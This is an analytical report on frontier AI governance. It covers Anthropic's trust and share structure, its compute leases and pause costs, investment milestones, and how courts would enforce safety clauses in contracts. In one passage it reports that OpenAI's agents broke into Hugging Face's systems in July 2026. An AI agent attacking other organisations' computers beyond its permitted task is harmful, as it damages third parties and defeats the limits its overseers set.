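This argument is persuasive about the Trust's survival, but it implies a limit on how much safety the Trust can secure. A Trust that stops before provoking a revolt can insist on precautions that do little harm to the business, but has to give way on those that do a lot. It could probably get an extra month of testing. It would have more trouble getting a year's delay that put OpenAI clearly ahead, and safety might depend on a delay like that. Fried was writing about an override held by investors. Founders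 and employees now hold it, so the limit depends on what they will tolerate, which could be more or less than investors would.

Fried also complains that needing the Trust's agreement can "throw sand in the gears" of a fast-moving business, but from a safety point of view, the arrangement is meant to cause some delay.

The Trust is not publicly known to have blocked or changed any decision at Anthropic. Bilanz reports that it can block important ones, but its publicly visible activity is choosing directors, such as Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, in April 2026. The lack of known interventions is only weak evidence that the Trust is passive. According to loops, it gets advance notice of matters including transfers of a sufficiently capable model, so it could object privately before anything happened. Anthropic also had little reason to publicize a disagreement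 with its trustees while it was seeking investment.

The trustees' backgrounds give some idea of what they would notice. In October 2026 there were four, with one seat empty:

- Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative
- Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank
- Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the US Federal Reserve
- Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist who advises the US government on national security

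The four trustees are accomplished people who understand institutions, and two of them know a lot about security. Anthropic lists AI safety first among their fields of expertise, but none of them is mainly known for it. Mowshowitz concludes that the Trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. It would probably spot a conflict of interest or a dishonest executive. It may be less able to tell whether a safety test missed something, and would then have to rely on the company's own researchers.

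In October, the board's safety and risk committee consisted of Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Both hold board seats that the Trust fills. OpenAI's equivalent committee can halt a release, but the Reuters report doesn't mention such a power for Anthropic's. Because the Trust controls most of the board, Nasdaq's rules exempt Anthropic from needing an independent nominating committee. Anthropic has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and a co-founder, on its nominating committee.

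### The pressures that remain

Denying investors control removes a real pressure on the company. Suppose a six-month delay would cut Anthropic's value by 5 percent, or $75 billion. An investor with 12 percent of the company would lose $9 billion and, without a vote, could do little except complain or sell. In a company with ordinary shares, a few investors like that could replace the board.

The structure is also a strong defence against a hostile buyer, such as a reckless company or a government's proxy trying to acquire a frontier model by buying its developer. Someone who bought every Class A share would still have only 49.9 percent of the general vote and no say over the Trust's four directors.

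But the same delay would cost each founder about $1 billion and an employee with $5 million of stock $250,000, and these people's votes do count. The founders' pledges would reduce their personal loss to about $200 million each, if they don't mind the charities losing the rest. Only the trustees have nothing to lose financially, and the others can overrule them.

The founders also have reasons to hurry that don't depend on their shares or on pressure from investors. According to Mowshowitz, the business plan in the S-1 centers on "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI, and Anthropic expects to fall behind its rivals if it doesn't manage this. Many safety researchers consider this one of the most dangerous things a developer could attempt. Mowshowitz also reads the filing as ruling out a slowdown by Anthropic alone. Anthropic would accept outside evaluators inside the company,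 but it wants the other measures for slowing the frontier to apply to the whole industry.

In their letter to investors, the founders are more cautious. They reserve the option to go slower if safety requires it, even if that makes Anthropic less competitive. As Vonk notes, their example is a model that Anthropic at first held back from wide release because it could break into computer systems. This is better evidence than the share structure because Anthropic actually did it. But it did so before the founders had their special share, so the new structure can't have been the reason. And because the founders only reserved the option to go slower, nobody could hold them to it.

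Opinions of the structure depend roughly on what people fear most, and those who worry about shareholders tend to like it. Fried prefers it to OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic chose its design deliberately while OpenAI had to build on a nonprofit, but he stresses that nobody has tested it under pressure. Popular AI grants that it could protect long-term research from demands for quick returns, but objects that it lets very few people make decisions about safety and access. Vonk goes further and argues that Anthropic has removed shareholder oversight on purpose, leaving governments as the only outside check.

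The corporate-law scholar Roberto Tallarita discussed the filing in November with Frazier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Safety Mission vs. Public-Company Pressure*, a podcast from the legal publication Lawfare. The podcast presents the structure as an experiment in corporate governance. The experiment will produce a result only when safety becomes expensive enough for the founders and the Trust to disagree in public. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, expects the share sale to put increasing pressure on the structure. Public shareholders can't vote the directors out, but they can sell their shares. If the share price falls, Anthropic will find it harder to pay staff in stock and raise money for its enormous computing commitments.

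## Do compute contracts restrain developers or push them to build faster?

A compute supplier can stop a developer's work by cutting off its access to chips, which is a stronger sanction than anything in the shareholder agreements. No supplier is publicly known to have done this on safety grounds. The same contracts commit developers to enormous payments, which they can keep up only by selling more AI. So far the contracts have pushed developers to build faster more than they have restrained them, although Anthropic now has enough cash to pause for several months.

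### SpaceX's lease to Anthropic

On 6 May 2026 Anthropic announced that it would take all the capacity of Colossus 1, SpaceX's data centre in Memphis, which has more than 220,000 Nvidia chips. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Signs Computing Deal With SpaceX to Meet AI Demand* (2026) noted that the companies did not disclose the terms. Both had good commercial reasons for the deal. Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that day that the company had planned for tenfold growth but was growing at a rate of 80-fold a year. Musk had built Colossus 1 to train Grok, which never had enough users to need all of the data centre's capacity.

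Musk then wrote in a reply on X that SpaceX could take its chips back if Anthropic's AI did things that "harm humanity". Roytburg (2026), in *Elon Musk called Anthropic ‘evil’ 3 months ago*, pointed out that the press release did not mention this right and that it was unclear whether the contract did. It is still unclear, because SpaceX did not file the contract and the exit terms Anthropic described in its October S-1 concern only notice periods.

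SpaceX and Musk also gave differing accounts of the lease's length. In the S-1 passage that Willison quotes, published on 20 May, SpaceX wrote that Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029 and that either side could terminate on 90 days' notice. Eight days later Musk called the deal a 180-day lease, with 90 days' notice on either side after that. Reuters noted that the filing did not mention a six-month lease. On 1 June SpaceX amended its prospectus to say that either side could give notice after an initial three months (Malik, 2026, *Elon Musk Says Anthropic-SpaceX Deal Is Short-Term*).

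Anthropic and SpaceX have since enlarged the deal and lengthened the initial period. By October, Anthropic had agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion, according to a comparison of the two companies' filings (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026, *Anthropic and SpaceX*). It would pay about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX delivered all the capacity, which Anthropic expected to happen in December.

| Account | Full monthly fee | First possible notice | Earliest exit |
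|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceX's S-1, 20 May | $1.25 billion | At once | 90 days after signing |
| Musk on X, 28 May | Not given | After 180 days | About nine months after signing |
| SpaceX's amended prospectus, 1 June | $1.25 billion | After three months | About six months after signing |
| Anthropic's S-1, 26 October | About $3.1 billion | January and March 2027, for two agreements | Early April and late May 2027 |

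Musk's version and the amended prospectus probably describe the same terms. The shortest time the lease could last is three months plus 90 days' notice, or about 180 days, and Musk may have mentioned the notice period twice. If the two conflict, the prospectus is better evidence because SpaceX's investors can sue over it.

### Who would judge harm to humanity?

Musk named no verifier in his post, so SpaceX would presumably decide whether Anthropic's AI had harmed humanity. That harm could include a cyberattack, mass unemployment or a chatbot whose politics Musk dislikes. The last is plausible because Musk called Anthropic "misanthropic" in February and accused it of hating Western civilisation, though he changed his mind after meeting its leaders in the spring. Gene Munster, an investor Roytburg interviewed, put the chance of the deal surviving two years at 80 percent and considered Musk's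 temperament a bigger risk than the wording of the clause.

SpaceX competes with Anthropic and could take the chips back to train Grok, leaving Anthropic struggling to serve its customers. Musk has openly given a commercial reason for wanting them. The Next Web's *Musk walks back the Anthropic Colossus deal to a six-month lease* quotes posts in which he promised Anthropic a "reasonable off-ramp" but said SpaceX might need the compute back if supplies got very tight. If SpaceX reclaimed the chips, outsiders would find it hard to tell whether Musk was motivated by concern for humanity or by commercial interest in Grok.

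From January 2027, SpaceX can terminate on 90 days' notice without giving a reason, so it would not need a harm clause to leave, but the clause would let it leave faster. Three months is too slow in an emergency, because a model that is breaking into computer networks can do its damage in hours. The clause would matter most before January 2027, while neither side can give notice at all. But SpaceX could also use the clause to hurt a competitor, and taking away half a data centre overnight would do that much more effectively than taking it away in three months.

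SpaceX would lose a lot of revenue by using either right. A single unnamed customer, which Bloomberg has reported is Anthropic, supplied 34.5 percent of its third-quarter revenue, or about $5.03 billion. SpaceX played down this dependence in June, when SEC staff asked whether it had considered filing the contracts. It replied that the capacity "would easily be redeployed to other customers" or could serve its own models. SpaceX had an interest in saying so, because it would have had to file contracts on which its business substantially depended. But the claim was plausible because chips were in short supply. *SpaceX, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, reports that Google had agreed to rent capacity from SpaceX for $920 million a month.

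SpaceX's willingness to cut off Anthropic's compute would depend heavily on the rental market. It would hesitate to do so even over a serious danger if it had no other customer, but it might do so over a trivial one if another customer were waiting to pay more.

Losing the lease would hurt Anthropic badly. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent about $9.9 billion on computing and related infrastructure in the third quarter, and that $5.0 billion of its compute came under short-term commitments. SpaceX received close to $5.0 billion from its unnamed customer. Neither company's filing connects the two figures, but if they refer to the same chips, SpaceX supplied about half of Anthropic's computing by cost. Its share by capacity would be smaller, because short-term compute is more expensive. Most of the long-term compute that would replace the lease arrives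 after the first notice date, so SpaceX's leverage will probably peak in the first half of 2027.

Even a well-meant withdrawal of compute would be a crude safety measure. Anthropic would decide what to cut, and it might protect its paying customers and its next big training run and cut safety research instead. If SpaceX then used the chips for Grok, total frontier training might not fall, and the effect on safety would depend on which developer was more careful.

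### Suspension under ordinary cloud terms

Cloud companies' standard agreements let them suspend customers who break an acceptable-use policy, which typically bans illegal activity and attacks on other people's systems. Amazon's standard agreement, for example, has allowed Amazon to suspend an account immediately if it determines that the customer's use poses a security risk to others. Large customers usually negotiate their own agreements, which may give them more time to fix a problem.

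A term like this is better suited to emergencies than a 90-day exit because it works quickly and "attacking another network" is far easier to verify than "harming humanity". It could plausibly have applied in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, since a customer's software was attacking someone else's computers. No cloud company is publicly known to have suspended OpenAI's service over the break-in. Suspension would have cut off a very large customer and everyone who relied on its products. OpenAI also learned of the attack only after it had happened.

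Acceptable-use terms also do little to prevent dangerous development. A developer can train a model capable of serious harm without breaching the terms, as long as the model has not yet caused any. The supplier often knows little about what a customer is running, and a developer would be reluctant to reveal this to a supplier that builds rival models.

### Paying for capacity whether or not it is used

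Many of the purchase commitments are take-or-pay, so the buyer pays for the capacity even if it leaves the chips idle. Suppose a training run would use $1 billion of computing and the developer expects it to bring in $800 million, after allowing for the risk that an accident would harm its own business. If the developer buys computing as it goes, it saves $200 million by cancelling the run. Under take-or-pay, it owes the $1 billion anyway, so it loses $800 million by cancelling, unless it has another good use for the chips.

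Anthropic's total commitments came to $900.9 billion in its November filing, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). That total includes most of the $417 billion in future leases highlighted in *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026). OpenAI's best-known commitment is its October 2025 promise to spend $250 billion on Microsoft's Azure. *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again* (Foley, 2026) reports that OpenAI accounted for 45 percent of Microsoft's $625 billion backlog of cloud orders, or about $281 billion.

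Customers have made much smaller commitments to the developers. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that about 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay by usage, many of which can cut back or leave with little or no notice. In June, Anthropic had about $10.8 billion of contracted sales still to deliver, compared with $70.7 billion of payments due in the year from October. Anthropic wrote in its S-1 that "We must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly". A developer in this position has a strong reason to release its next model on time.

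The data centre owners also need the money. They can finance their buildings because Anthropic has promised to pay them (Global Data Center Hub, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*). An owner with lenders to repay cannot easily let Anthropic off a year's rent, even if it sympathises with the reason for a pause.

Anthropic has some protection against this pressure. Amodei said in December 2025 that the company plans its commitments around a low-growth scenario, near the 10th percentile of its forecasts. If it kept to that rule, it should be able to pay its bills even if it grows much more slowly than it expects. About $213.8 billion of the commitments are also conditional or terminable, for instance if a supplier fails to raise the money to build. A $34.9 billion commitment to the cloud company Lambda ends if Lambda does not secure a lease on its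 site. It is unclear how much of the $213.8 billion Anthropic could choose to cancel. Only about $4.3 billion of it was due by September 2027, so these terms offer little relief in the near term.

Lenders may slow AI development more than any safety clause does. If they doubt they will be repaid, data centres open late or not at all. But if the rent looks secure, they will lend as readily for a reckless developer's data centre as for a careful one's.

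A developer can also buy flexibility through short-term contracts. Anthropic disclosed that its short-term compute costs significantly more than comparable capacity under multi-year contracts. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company went from a $974 million operating profit in the second quarter to a $567 million loss in the third. The main reasons were the short-term compute and $2.0 billion of charges for matching donations. Flexibility is worth paying for if a developer thinks it may need to stop. However, Anthropic attributes its short-term purchases to high demand and intends to replace them with long-term capacity, which will save money but make a pause more expensive.

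### What a pause would cost

The SpaceX lease gives the simplest estimate of the cost of leaving. Three months' notice would have cost $3.75 billion at the May price and would cost about $9.3 billion at the full October price. Leaving would cost Anthropic more if it decided to do so in early December 2026, because it could not yet give notice. It would owe about four months' fees on one agreement and six on the other, or between $12 billion and $19 billion in total, depending on how the $3.1 billion monthly fee is split between them. It could keep using the chips during those months.

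A pause in research would affect much more than one lease. Payments total $900.9 billion and are far from even. Of that total, $70.7 billion falls due in the year to September 2027, a further $380.9 billion by the end of 2030, and almost all the rest over the following 15 years. Spreading the $417 billion of future leases evenly over ten years would understate the payments, at about $21 billion for half a year.

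Some of this capacity would stay in use. In the first half of 2026 Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on computing for research and future models and $2.4 billion on computing for its customers, so about 80 percent went to research. The table applies that share to the payment schedule. The last column gives the figures if Anthropic recovers half the cost of the idle capacity by using it for something else.

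| Six-month pause during | All payments | Research share | If half is recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2026 to September 2027 | $35 billion | $28 billion | $14 billion |
| October 2027 to December 2030 | $59 billion | $47 billion | $23 billion |
| 2031 to 2045 | $15 billion | $12 billion | $6 billion |

These figures are rough, because they assume that payments are even within each period and that research keeps its share. They also assume that Anthropic stops all research, while a real pause might cover only the largest training runs. The last row is a poor guide to the 2030s, since Anthropic will surely sign more contracts by then. The schedule does show that a pause becomes much more expensive after 2027.

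Anthropic could afford the $28 billion for idle capacity. The cash that Mowshowitz counted and the proceeds of the share sales total well over $200 billion, so this would use a little over a tenth of it. A long pause is more worrying. At the third-quarter rate, revenue would be about $68 billion a year, while payments from October 2027 to the end of 2030 average $117 billion a year. The gap would exhaust today's cash in about five years, even without counting staff pay. The cash would run out sooner if customers left for rivals with newer models, and losing them is probably a bigger deterrent to pausing than the idle chips.

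### Can idle capacity earn its keep?

Chips used for training can also serve customers. Anthropic was short of computing power for much of 2026 and had to limit usage, so it could quickly have used some of its research capacity to serve customers. Serving customers is also very profitable. In the first half of the year, Anthropic took in $16.3 billion and spent $2.4 billion on computing for customers, or almost $7 of revenue for each dollar spent. At that ratio, it could cover the $28 billion by redirecting about 15 percent of the idle research capacity.

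Finding the customers would be difficult. Another $28 billion in six months would mean selling nearly twice as much as in the third quarter. This isn't absurd, since Anthropic's revenue grew by 47 percent in that quarter, but much of that growth would have happened without a pause and so can't count towards the cost of the pause. Filling the whole research capacity would take about five times the first-half demand. Anthropic could attract more customers by lowering its prices, at the expense of the $7.

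Anthropic might also resell the capacity or hand it back, if its contracts allow this. SpaceX's answer to the SEC suggests that buyers were easy to find in June 2026. But the most likely buyers are other AI developers, so a company that paused alone would probably be renting capacity to the competitors it is worried about. If all the leading developers paused together, they would all have surplus capacity to sell and few buyers. Resale would therefore recover less of the cost of a joint pause, which would slow AI development as a whole more than a pause by one company.

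On balance, the reply is right about short pauses by a single developer, which would probably cost much less than the payments for idle compute suggest. It is less convincing about a coordinated pause or one that lasts for years.

### What the milestones reward

Some funding arrives only when a developer or its supplier meets a condition. *Amazon and Google have billions riding on Anthropic* (Nolan, 2026) reports that in April 2026 Google committed $10 billion to Anthropic immediately and another $30 billion that depends on revenue targets. Such targets can give a developer a strong incentive to release models sooner when it is close to meeting one. A developer that is $200 million short of a target worth $10 billion in funding has a much stronger reason to release a model two weeks early than the $200 million alone would give it. The incentive is worth less than $10 billion, however, because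 the investor gets shares in return, and less still if the developer can easily raise money elsewhere.

Amazon's credit facility for Anthropic instead becomes available as Amazon delivers computing capacity, according to capefearadvisors, and expires thirty months after Anthropic's public listing. Anthropic therefore doesn't have to reach a sales target to borrow, but the loans grow with the computing it has to pay for, so the facility makes expansion easier.

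Amazon also planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI, which in turn planned to use two gigawatts of capacity on Amazon's Trainium chips. Press reports say part of the money depends on OpenAI going public or reaching AGI, but this is best treated as unconfirmed because neither the condition's wording nor a definition of AGI is public. If the reports are right, OpenAI would receive more of Amazon's money on reaching AGI, whereas under the old AGI clause with Microsoft, the investor stood to lose its rights when OpenAI declared AGI. Both terms would give OpenAI a reason to declare AGI early. Tying the money to a public listing rewards growth, though a listing would also bring more disclosure.

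In October 2025 the chip designer AMD gave OpenAI warrants, which are rights to buy shares at a fixed price, for up to 160 million AMD shares at one cent each. OpenAI earns the warrants in stages as it buys up to six gigawatts of AMD's chips and as AMD's share price rises. The last stage requires a share price of $600, at which all 160 million shares would be worth $96 billion. If OpenAI stopped buying chips because it thought the next model was too dangerous to train, it would forfeit the warrants it had not yet earned. In AMD's July 2026 deal with Anthropic, which covers up to two gigawatts of computing capacity, AMD instead takes a stake of up to $5 billion in Anthropic.

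| Deal | Known or reported condition | What it rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Google's later investments in Anthropic | Revenue targets | Sales |
| Amazon's credit facility for Anthropic | Delivery of capacity by Amazon | Building data centres |
| Amazon's investment in OpenAI | Reportedly a public listing or AGI | Growth, or declaring AGI |
| AMD's warrants to OpenAI | Chip purchases and AMD's share price | Buying chips |

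None of the known conditions depends on a safety test, because investors care about revenue and gigawatts and both are simple to count. But a contract could easily also require, for example, that an outside evaluator has tested the developer's latest model. No investor is known to have asked for such a requirement.

### From one supplier to many

A supplier's power to stop a developer depends on whether the developer can buy computing from another supplier. Until January 2025 OpenAI had to get its cloud computing from Microsoft, which is one reason its board was in a weak position when it dismissed Altman in November 2023.

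In October 2025 Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal on OpenAI's computing, in a deal that included OpenAI's commitment to buy $250 billion of Azure services. OpenAI, which was already using Google's cloud, added Amazon's in November 2025 and expanded the Amazon deal in February 2026. Foley recalls that Microsoft "made some noises" about disputing the expanded deal but took no legal action, and in April Microsoft agreed that OpenAI could sell its products on any cloud. Microsoft thus traded much of its power to stop OpenAI by withholding computing for a greater financial interest in OpenAI's growth.

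Anthropic spread its purchases more widely from the start. The cloud minimums that Sean lists and the SpaceX lease show that little of the total depends on any one company.

| Supplier | Anthropic's commitment | Share of the four |
|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $121.3 billion | 31 percent |
| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | 30 percent |
| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | 28 percent |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | 11 percent |

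If one of these companies refused to host a model it considered dangerous, Anthropic could move the model to the other three. It might need months to replace the capacity, as the SpaceX lease shows, but it would not have to stop. The suppliers could have much more effect if they all refused together. But each would be tempted to take the business the others turned away, and competition authorities could see an agreement among them as an illegal boycott.

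Having several suppliers also protects a developer from abuse. No single company can shut Anthropic down, which is reassuring when a supplier is a competitor with a vague right to reclaim its chips. But this also means that a supplier with a sincere and well-founded objection can't shut it down. Exclusivity would be worth preserving for safety only if the exclusive supplier were likely to use its power well, and Microsoft's years as OpenAI's only cloud provider give little evidence of that.

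## Who could enforce a safety clause, and what would a court do?

Normally only the company that received a safety promise can enforce it in court. That company may have lost no money from the breach, and it can agree with the developer to remove the promise from the contract instead of suing. A judge could order a developer to withdraw an untested model, but only if someone with the right to sue asked in time.

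Suppose an investor owns 10 percent of a developer, and their contract forbids the developer to release a frontier model until an outside evaluator confirms that it has passed certain security tests. After a rival announces a launch, the developer releases its model before the evaluator has finished, and the early release raises the developer's value by $2 billion.

American technology companies usually choose the law of Delaware, California or New York for large contracts. The three states have similar rules on most of the points below.

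### Who may sue

The investor may sue because the developer made the promise to it. People outside the contract usually can't, even if the test would have protected them. If criminals used the model to shut down a hospital's computers, the hospital could sue for breach of contract only if it showed that it was a third-party beneficiary, an outsider to whom the contract gives a right of its own.

California's test for whether a third party can sue under a contract comes from *Goonewardene v. ADP*, a 2019 decision of the state's Supreme Court. A worker sued the company that calculated her pay, arguing that she benefited from its contract with her employer. The court asked whether benefiting her was a motivating purpose of the contract, and whether letting her sue would fit the contract's objectives and the two companies' reasonable expectations. It decided that the purpose was to help the employer,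 so she could not sue under the contract.

The hospital has a better argument about purpose than the worker does, because a security test exists largely to protect organisations like it. It would probably still lose on the contracting parties' expectations, since few companies would knowingly let everyone with a computer network sue them for breach. New York's courts are at least as strict, and generally look for wording that clearly allows the outsider to enforce the promise. Many commercial contracts also expressly rule out all third-party beneficiaries.

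The hospital could sue for negligence instead, which doesn't require a contract. It would have to prove that the developer owed it a duty of care and that the untested model caused the attack. The broken promise might help as evidence of what the developer considered careful.

### What the investor must prove

The breach is easy to prove here, because the model is on sale and the evaluator hasn't confirmed anything. The investor must also sue within the time limit, which for a written contract is usually three years in Delaware, four in California and six in New York.

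Vaguer wording would make the case much harder. Microsoft's October 2025 licence to post-AGI models, for instance, required "appropriate safety guardrails". Judges rarely refuse to enforce a term in a signed commercial contract because it is vague. They ask what a reasonable person in the parties' position would have understood, and if the words allow more than one meaning, they look at emails, earlier dealings and industry practice. Each side would hire experts on guardrails. A developer could probably defend anything that a respectable share of the field considered adequate, so a term like this mainly rules out extreme carelessness.

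A developer might avoid an open breach by calling the new model an "update" or choosing the easiest version of the test. Courts in all three states read a duty of good faith and fair dealing into every contract. This duty stops a party from using its discretion to deny the other what they agreed. But judges use it to fill gaps and won't let it override the written terms. Delaware's judges are especially reluctant to give a party protection that it could have negotiated. If the contract lets the developer choose the tests "in its sole discretion", the investor would struggle to challenge an easy one.

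The law deals better with a developer that refuses to give the evaluator access. Under the prevention doctrine, a party that wrongfully stops a condition from occurring can't benefit from the condition's absence. If the contract restricts releases only after a failed test, a developer that owes the evaluator access can't escape the restriction by blocking the test. It could still escape if the contract set no deadline for the test.

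### Damages and penalties

A court normally awards enough money to put the injured party where it would have been if the other side had kept its promise. The breach raised the value of this investor's 10 percent stake by $200 million, so if nothing goes wrong with the model, a court might award the investor only a token dollar.

Suppose attacks using the model cost hospitals and banks $5 billion, and the developer pays $500 million of that in settlements. The investor's share of those settlements is $50 million, so it is still $150 million better off than if the developer had waited. The investor can't recover the other $4.5 billion on behalf of the victims, because it didn't suffer that loss.

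Delaware's Court of Chancery, which specialises in business disputes, faced a similar problem after Elon Musk tried to back out of buying Twitter in 2022. Under the merger agreement, Twitter's damages included the premium its stockholders would have received. In *Crispo v. Musk* (2023), the court reasoned that Twitter had no claim of its own to that premium, so a term awarding it to Twitter would only punish the buyer. Delaware's legislature changed the rule for merger agreements the following year but did not create a similar rule for promises that protect the public.

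The parties can try to solve the problem by fixing a sum in advance. Courts generally enforce such a term if the loss was hard to estimate and the sum was a reasonable forecast, but they refuse to enforce a penalty. Let *G* be the developer's gain from an early release, *L* the agreed sum and *p* the probability that the investor sues and collects. Breaking the promise pays when

*G* > *p* × *L*.

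If the developer gains $2 billion from a breach and the investor has a 50 percent chance of collecting, the agreed sum has to exceed $4 billion to deter the developer. But the investor might struggle to justify forecasting its own losses at more than a few hundred million dollars. If the judge rejects the agreed sum and the investor proves an actual loss of $300 million, the developer pays $300 million after gaining $2 billion. California law is somewhat more favorable to the investor. It presumes that an agreed sum in a commercial contract is valid, and the developer has to show that it was unreasonable when the parties signed.

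Making a payment conditional on a safety test is legally safer than fining the developer for skipping it. In *Cantor Fitzgerald v. Ainslie* (2024), the Delaware Supreme Court enforced a partnership agreement that let the firm withhold money from former partners who competed with it. The court treated not competing as a condition of payment and did not review whether that condition was reasonable. An investor that withholds its next $2 billion from a developer that skipped a test could make the same argument. Like SoftBank in its 2025 deal with OpenAI, the investor wouldn't have to sue first.

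### Stopping the release

An injunction is a court order to do something or to stop doing it. The investor would ask a judge to order the developer to withdraw the model until the evaluator finishes. Its weak claim for money helps, because courts are more willing to issue injunctions when money is an inadequate remedy. However, the investor normally has to show that it would itself suffer harm that money can't repair, which may be difficult for a company that is $200 million richer. Many contracts therefore state that a breach would cause irreparable harm, and Delaware's courts often accept this.

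A judge can issue a temporary order within days. The developer can then switch off a model that runs only in data centres it controls, but no order will retrieve copies of a model whose weights have been published. The investor should therefore go to court before the release, but it can do so only if it knows the developer plans to skip the test.

Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's nonprofit mission shows how hard it is to get an early court order when the facts are disputed. On 29 November 2024, he asked the court to block an early version of OpenAI's recapitalisation, according to a filing by OpenAI (2026). Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused, saying that the balance would "certainly tip" towards Musk if his donations had created a charitable trust, but that it was unclear whether they had (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI completed a revised recapitalisation in October 2025, six months before the trial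 began.

A contract may send disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a court. The parties can choose someone who understands AI evaluations, and the main arbitration organisations can appoint an emergency arbitrator within a day or two. But arbitration is usually confidential, so the public might never learn that a developer had released an untested model. Courts overturn arbitrators' decisions only on narrow grounds such as corruption, and misunderstanding the safety evidence would not normally be enough. If the developer ignored the arbitrator's order, the investor would need a court to enforce it.

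### The power to delete the clause

The investor in this example probably won't sue. It has already gained $200 million, and the developer, which gained far more, can offer it cheaper shares or better access to the next model in return for a waiver. The law allows this and doesn't require anyone to tell the hospital.

The main weakness of a safety clause in an ordinary contract, however well drafted, is that the parties can agree to remove it. OpenAI and Microsoft apparently removed their AGI clause in April 2026 by signing an amendment.

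A term that forbids amendments doesn't prevent the parties from agreeing to one. As the New York judge Benjamin Cardozo wrote in *Beatty v. Guggenheim Exploration* (1919), "The clause which forbids a change, may be changed like any other." Requiring waivers to be in writing stops the developer from claiming one that the investor never gave, but both parties can still sign one. The investor can also lose its rights through inaction. If it accepts three untested releases without complaint, the developer will argue that the investor has waived the requirement for the fourth.

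Companies would find it harder to ignore an outsider with the right to enforce a safety clause, but they may be able to remove that right. California's civil code lets a person enforce a contract made expressly for their benefit only until the parties rescind it. Under a rule that many American courts follow, the parties can no longer change such a promise once the beneficiary has sued to enforce it, justifiably relied on it, or accepted it at either party's request. A hospital that the clause was meant to protect would therefore have to learn of it before the companies deleted it. The attorneys general's agreements with OpenAI avoid part of this problem because a public official has to consent to changes.

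Still, the parties need some power to waive a safety clause. A test can become obsolete, or the evaluator can go out of business, and a clause that nobody could waive might then keep a harmless model off the market for years. But the companies decide for themselves whether a waiver corrects a mistake or removes a protection.

A party that refuses to give up a term may also face retaliation outside the contract. In early 2026 the Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk, which threatened its business with defence contractors. Anthropic challenged the measures in court, with mixed early results. The Pentagon was a customer rather than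 an investor, but a commercial partner could also retaliate. For example, a cloud company that lost a dispute over a safety test could offer worse terms on the next chip contract.

### How far a Delaware board can bind itself

The developer might also argue that the clause was never valid. Section 141(a) of Delaware's corporation law puts the board in charge of managing the company, and a contract that lets one stockholder make a major decision could conflict with that rule.

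The leading case concerns the investment bank Moelis & Company. Before going public in 2014, the bank signed an agreement that gave its founder, Ken Moelis, vetoes over certain corporate actions and a say in who sat on the board. A pension fund that owned shares sued nine years later. In 2024 the Court of Chancery found several of the terms invalid because they substantially limited the directors' ability to use their best judgement. According to the law firm Cooley (2026), the court recognised that the same terms would have survived if the bank had put them in its charter.

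Companies with similar agreements were alarmed, and Delaware's legislature quickly added section 122(18) to the law, effective 1 August 2024. According to the law firm Baker Donelson, the section authorises such agreements with stockholders if the terms would be lawful in a charter and don't break other mandatory rules.

The new section did not apply to lawsuits that were already under way, so the Moelis case continued under the old law. On 20 January 2026 the Delaware Supreme Court reversed the decision because the pension fund had sued too late. The fund had argued that time limits were irrelevant because the terms were void. The court held that an act is void only if the company could not lawfully do it by any route, and Moelis & Company could have adopted the terms by putting them in its charter. *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Invalidation Of Stockholder Agreement*, by Hoggatt, Hoschander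 and Goudiss, mentions that this was a realistic option because the founder was also the controlling stockholder. The terms were therefore at most voidable, and the three-year limit for challenging them ran from the signing in 2014.

The Delaware Supreme Court did not decide whether the terms were valid (Debevoise, *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Court of Chancery’s Ruling in Moelis*, 2026), and it vacated the lower court's ruling on that question, according to McGuireWoods. For agreements signed today, section 122(18) matters more than *Moelis*.

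An investor that owns shares in a Delaware developer can therefore probably hold a valid veto over releases. The section also lets a company promise to get consent from people who aren't stockholders, so the contract could give the veto to the evaluator. A cloud supplier without shares needs the section less, because ordinary commercial contracts often limit what companies can do and rarely raise a problem under section 141(a).

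Stockholders can still challenge how someone uses a right. For example, if the investor blocks a release on safety grounds in the same month that it launches a competing model, another stockholder could argue that this use of the veto was improper, even if the veto itself was valid. Directors also keep their fiduciary duties, so they can't defend every decision by pointing to a contract they signed.

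Company law is thus a smaller obstacle to a safety clause than it seemed in early 2024. The *Moelis* decision and the new section make such a clause harder for stockholders to attack, but they give the same protection to an investor's veto over safety spending.

### Suing over a public purpose

OpenAI and Anthropic are public benefit corporations, so their directors must weigh a public purpose against profit, but members of the public can't enforce that duty. Under section 367 of Delaware's corporation law, shareholders can sue to enforce it only if they together own at least 2 percent of the company's shares. If the shares trade on a national stock exchange, a combined stake worth at least $2 million also qualifies.

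The threshold is therefore much lower for Anthropic than for OpenAI. At the $83 offer price, about 24,100 shares of Anthropic were worth $2 million, which a well-funded campaign group could afford. Two percent of OpenAI was worth about $17 billion at its March 2026 valuation of $852 billion. The lower threshold would apply to OpenAI too once it listed its shares.

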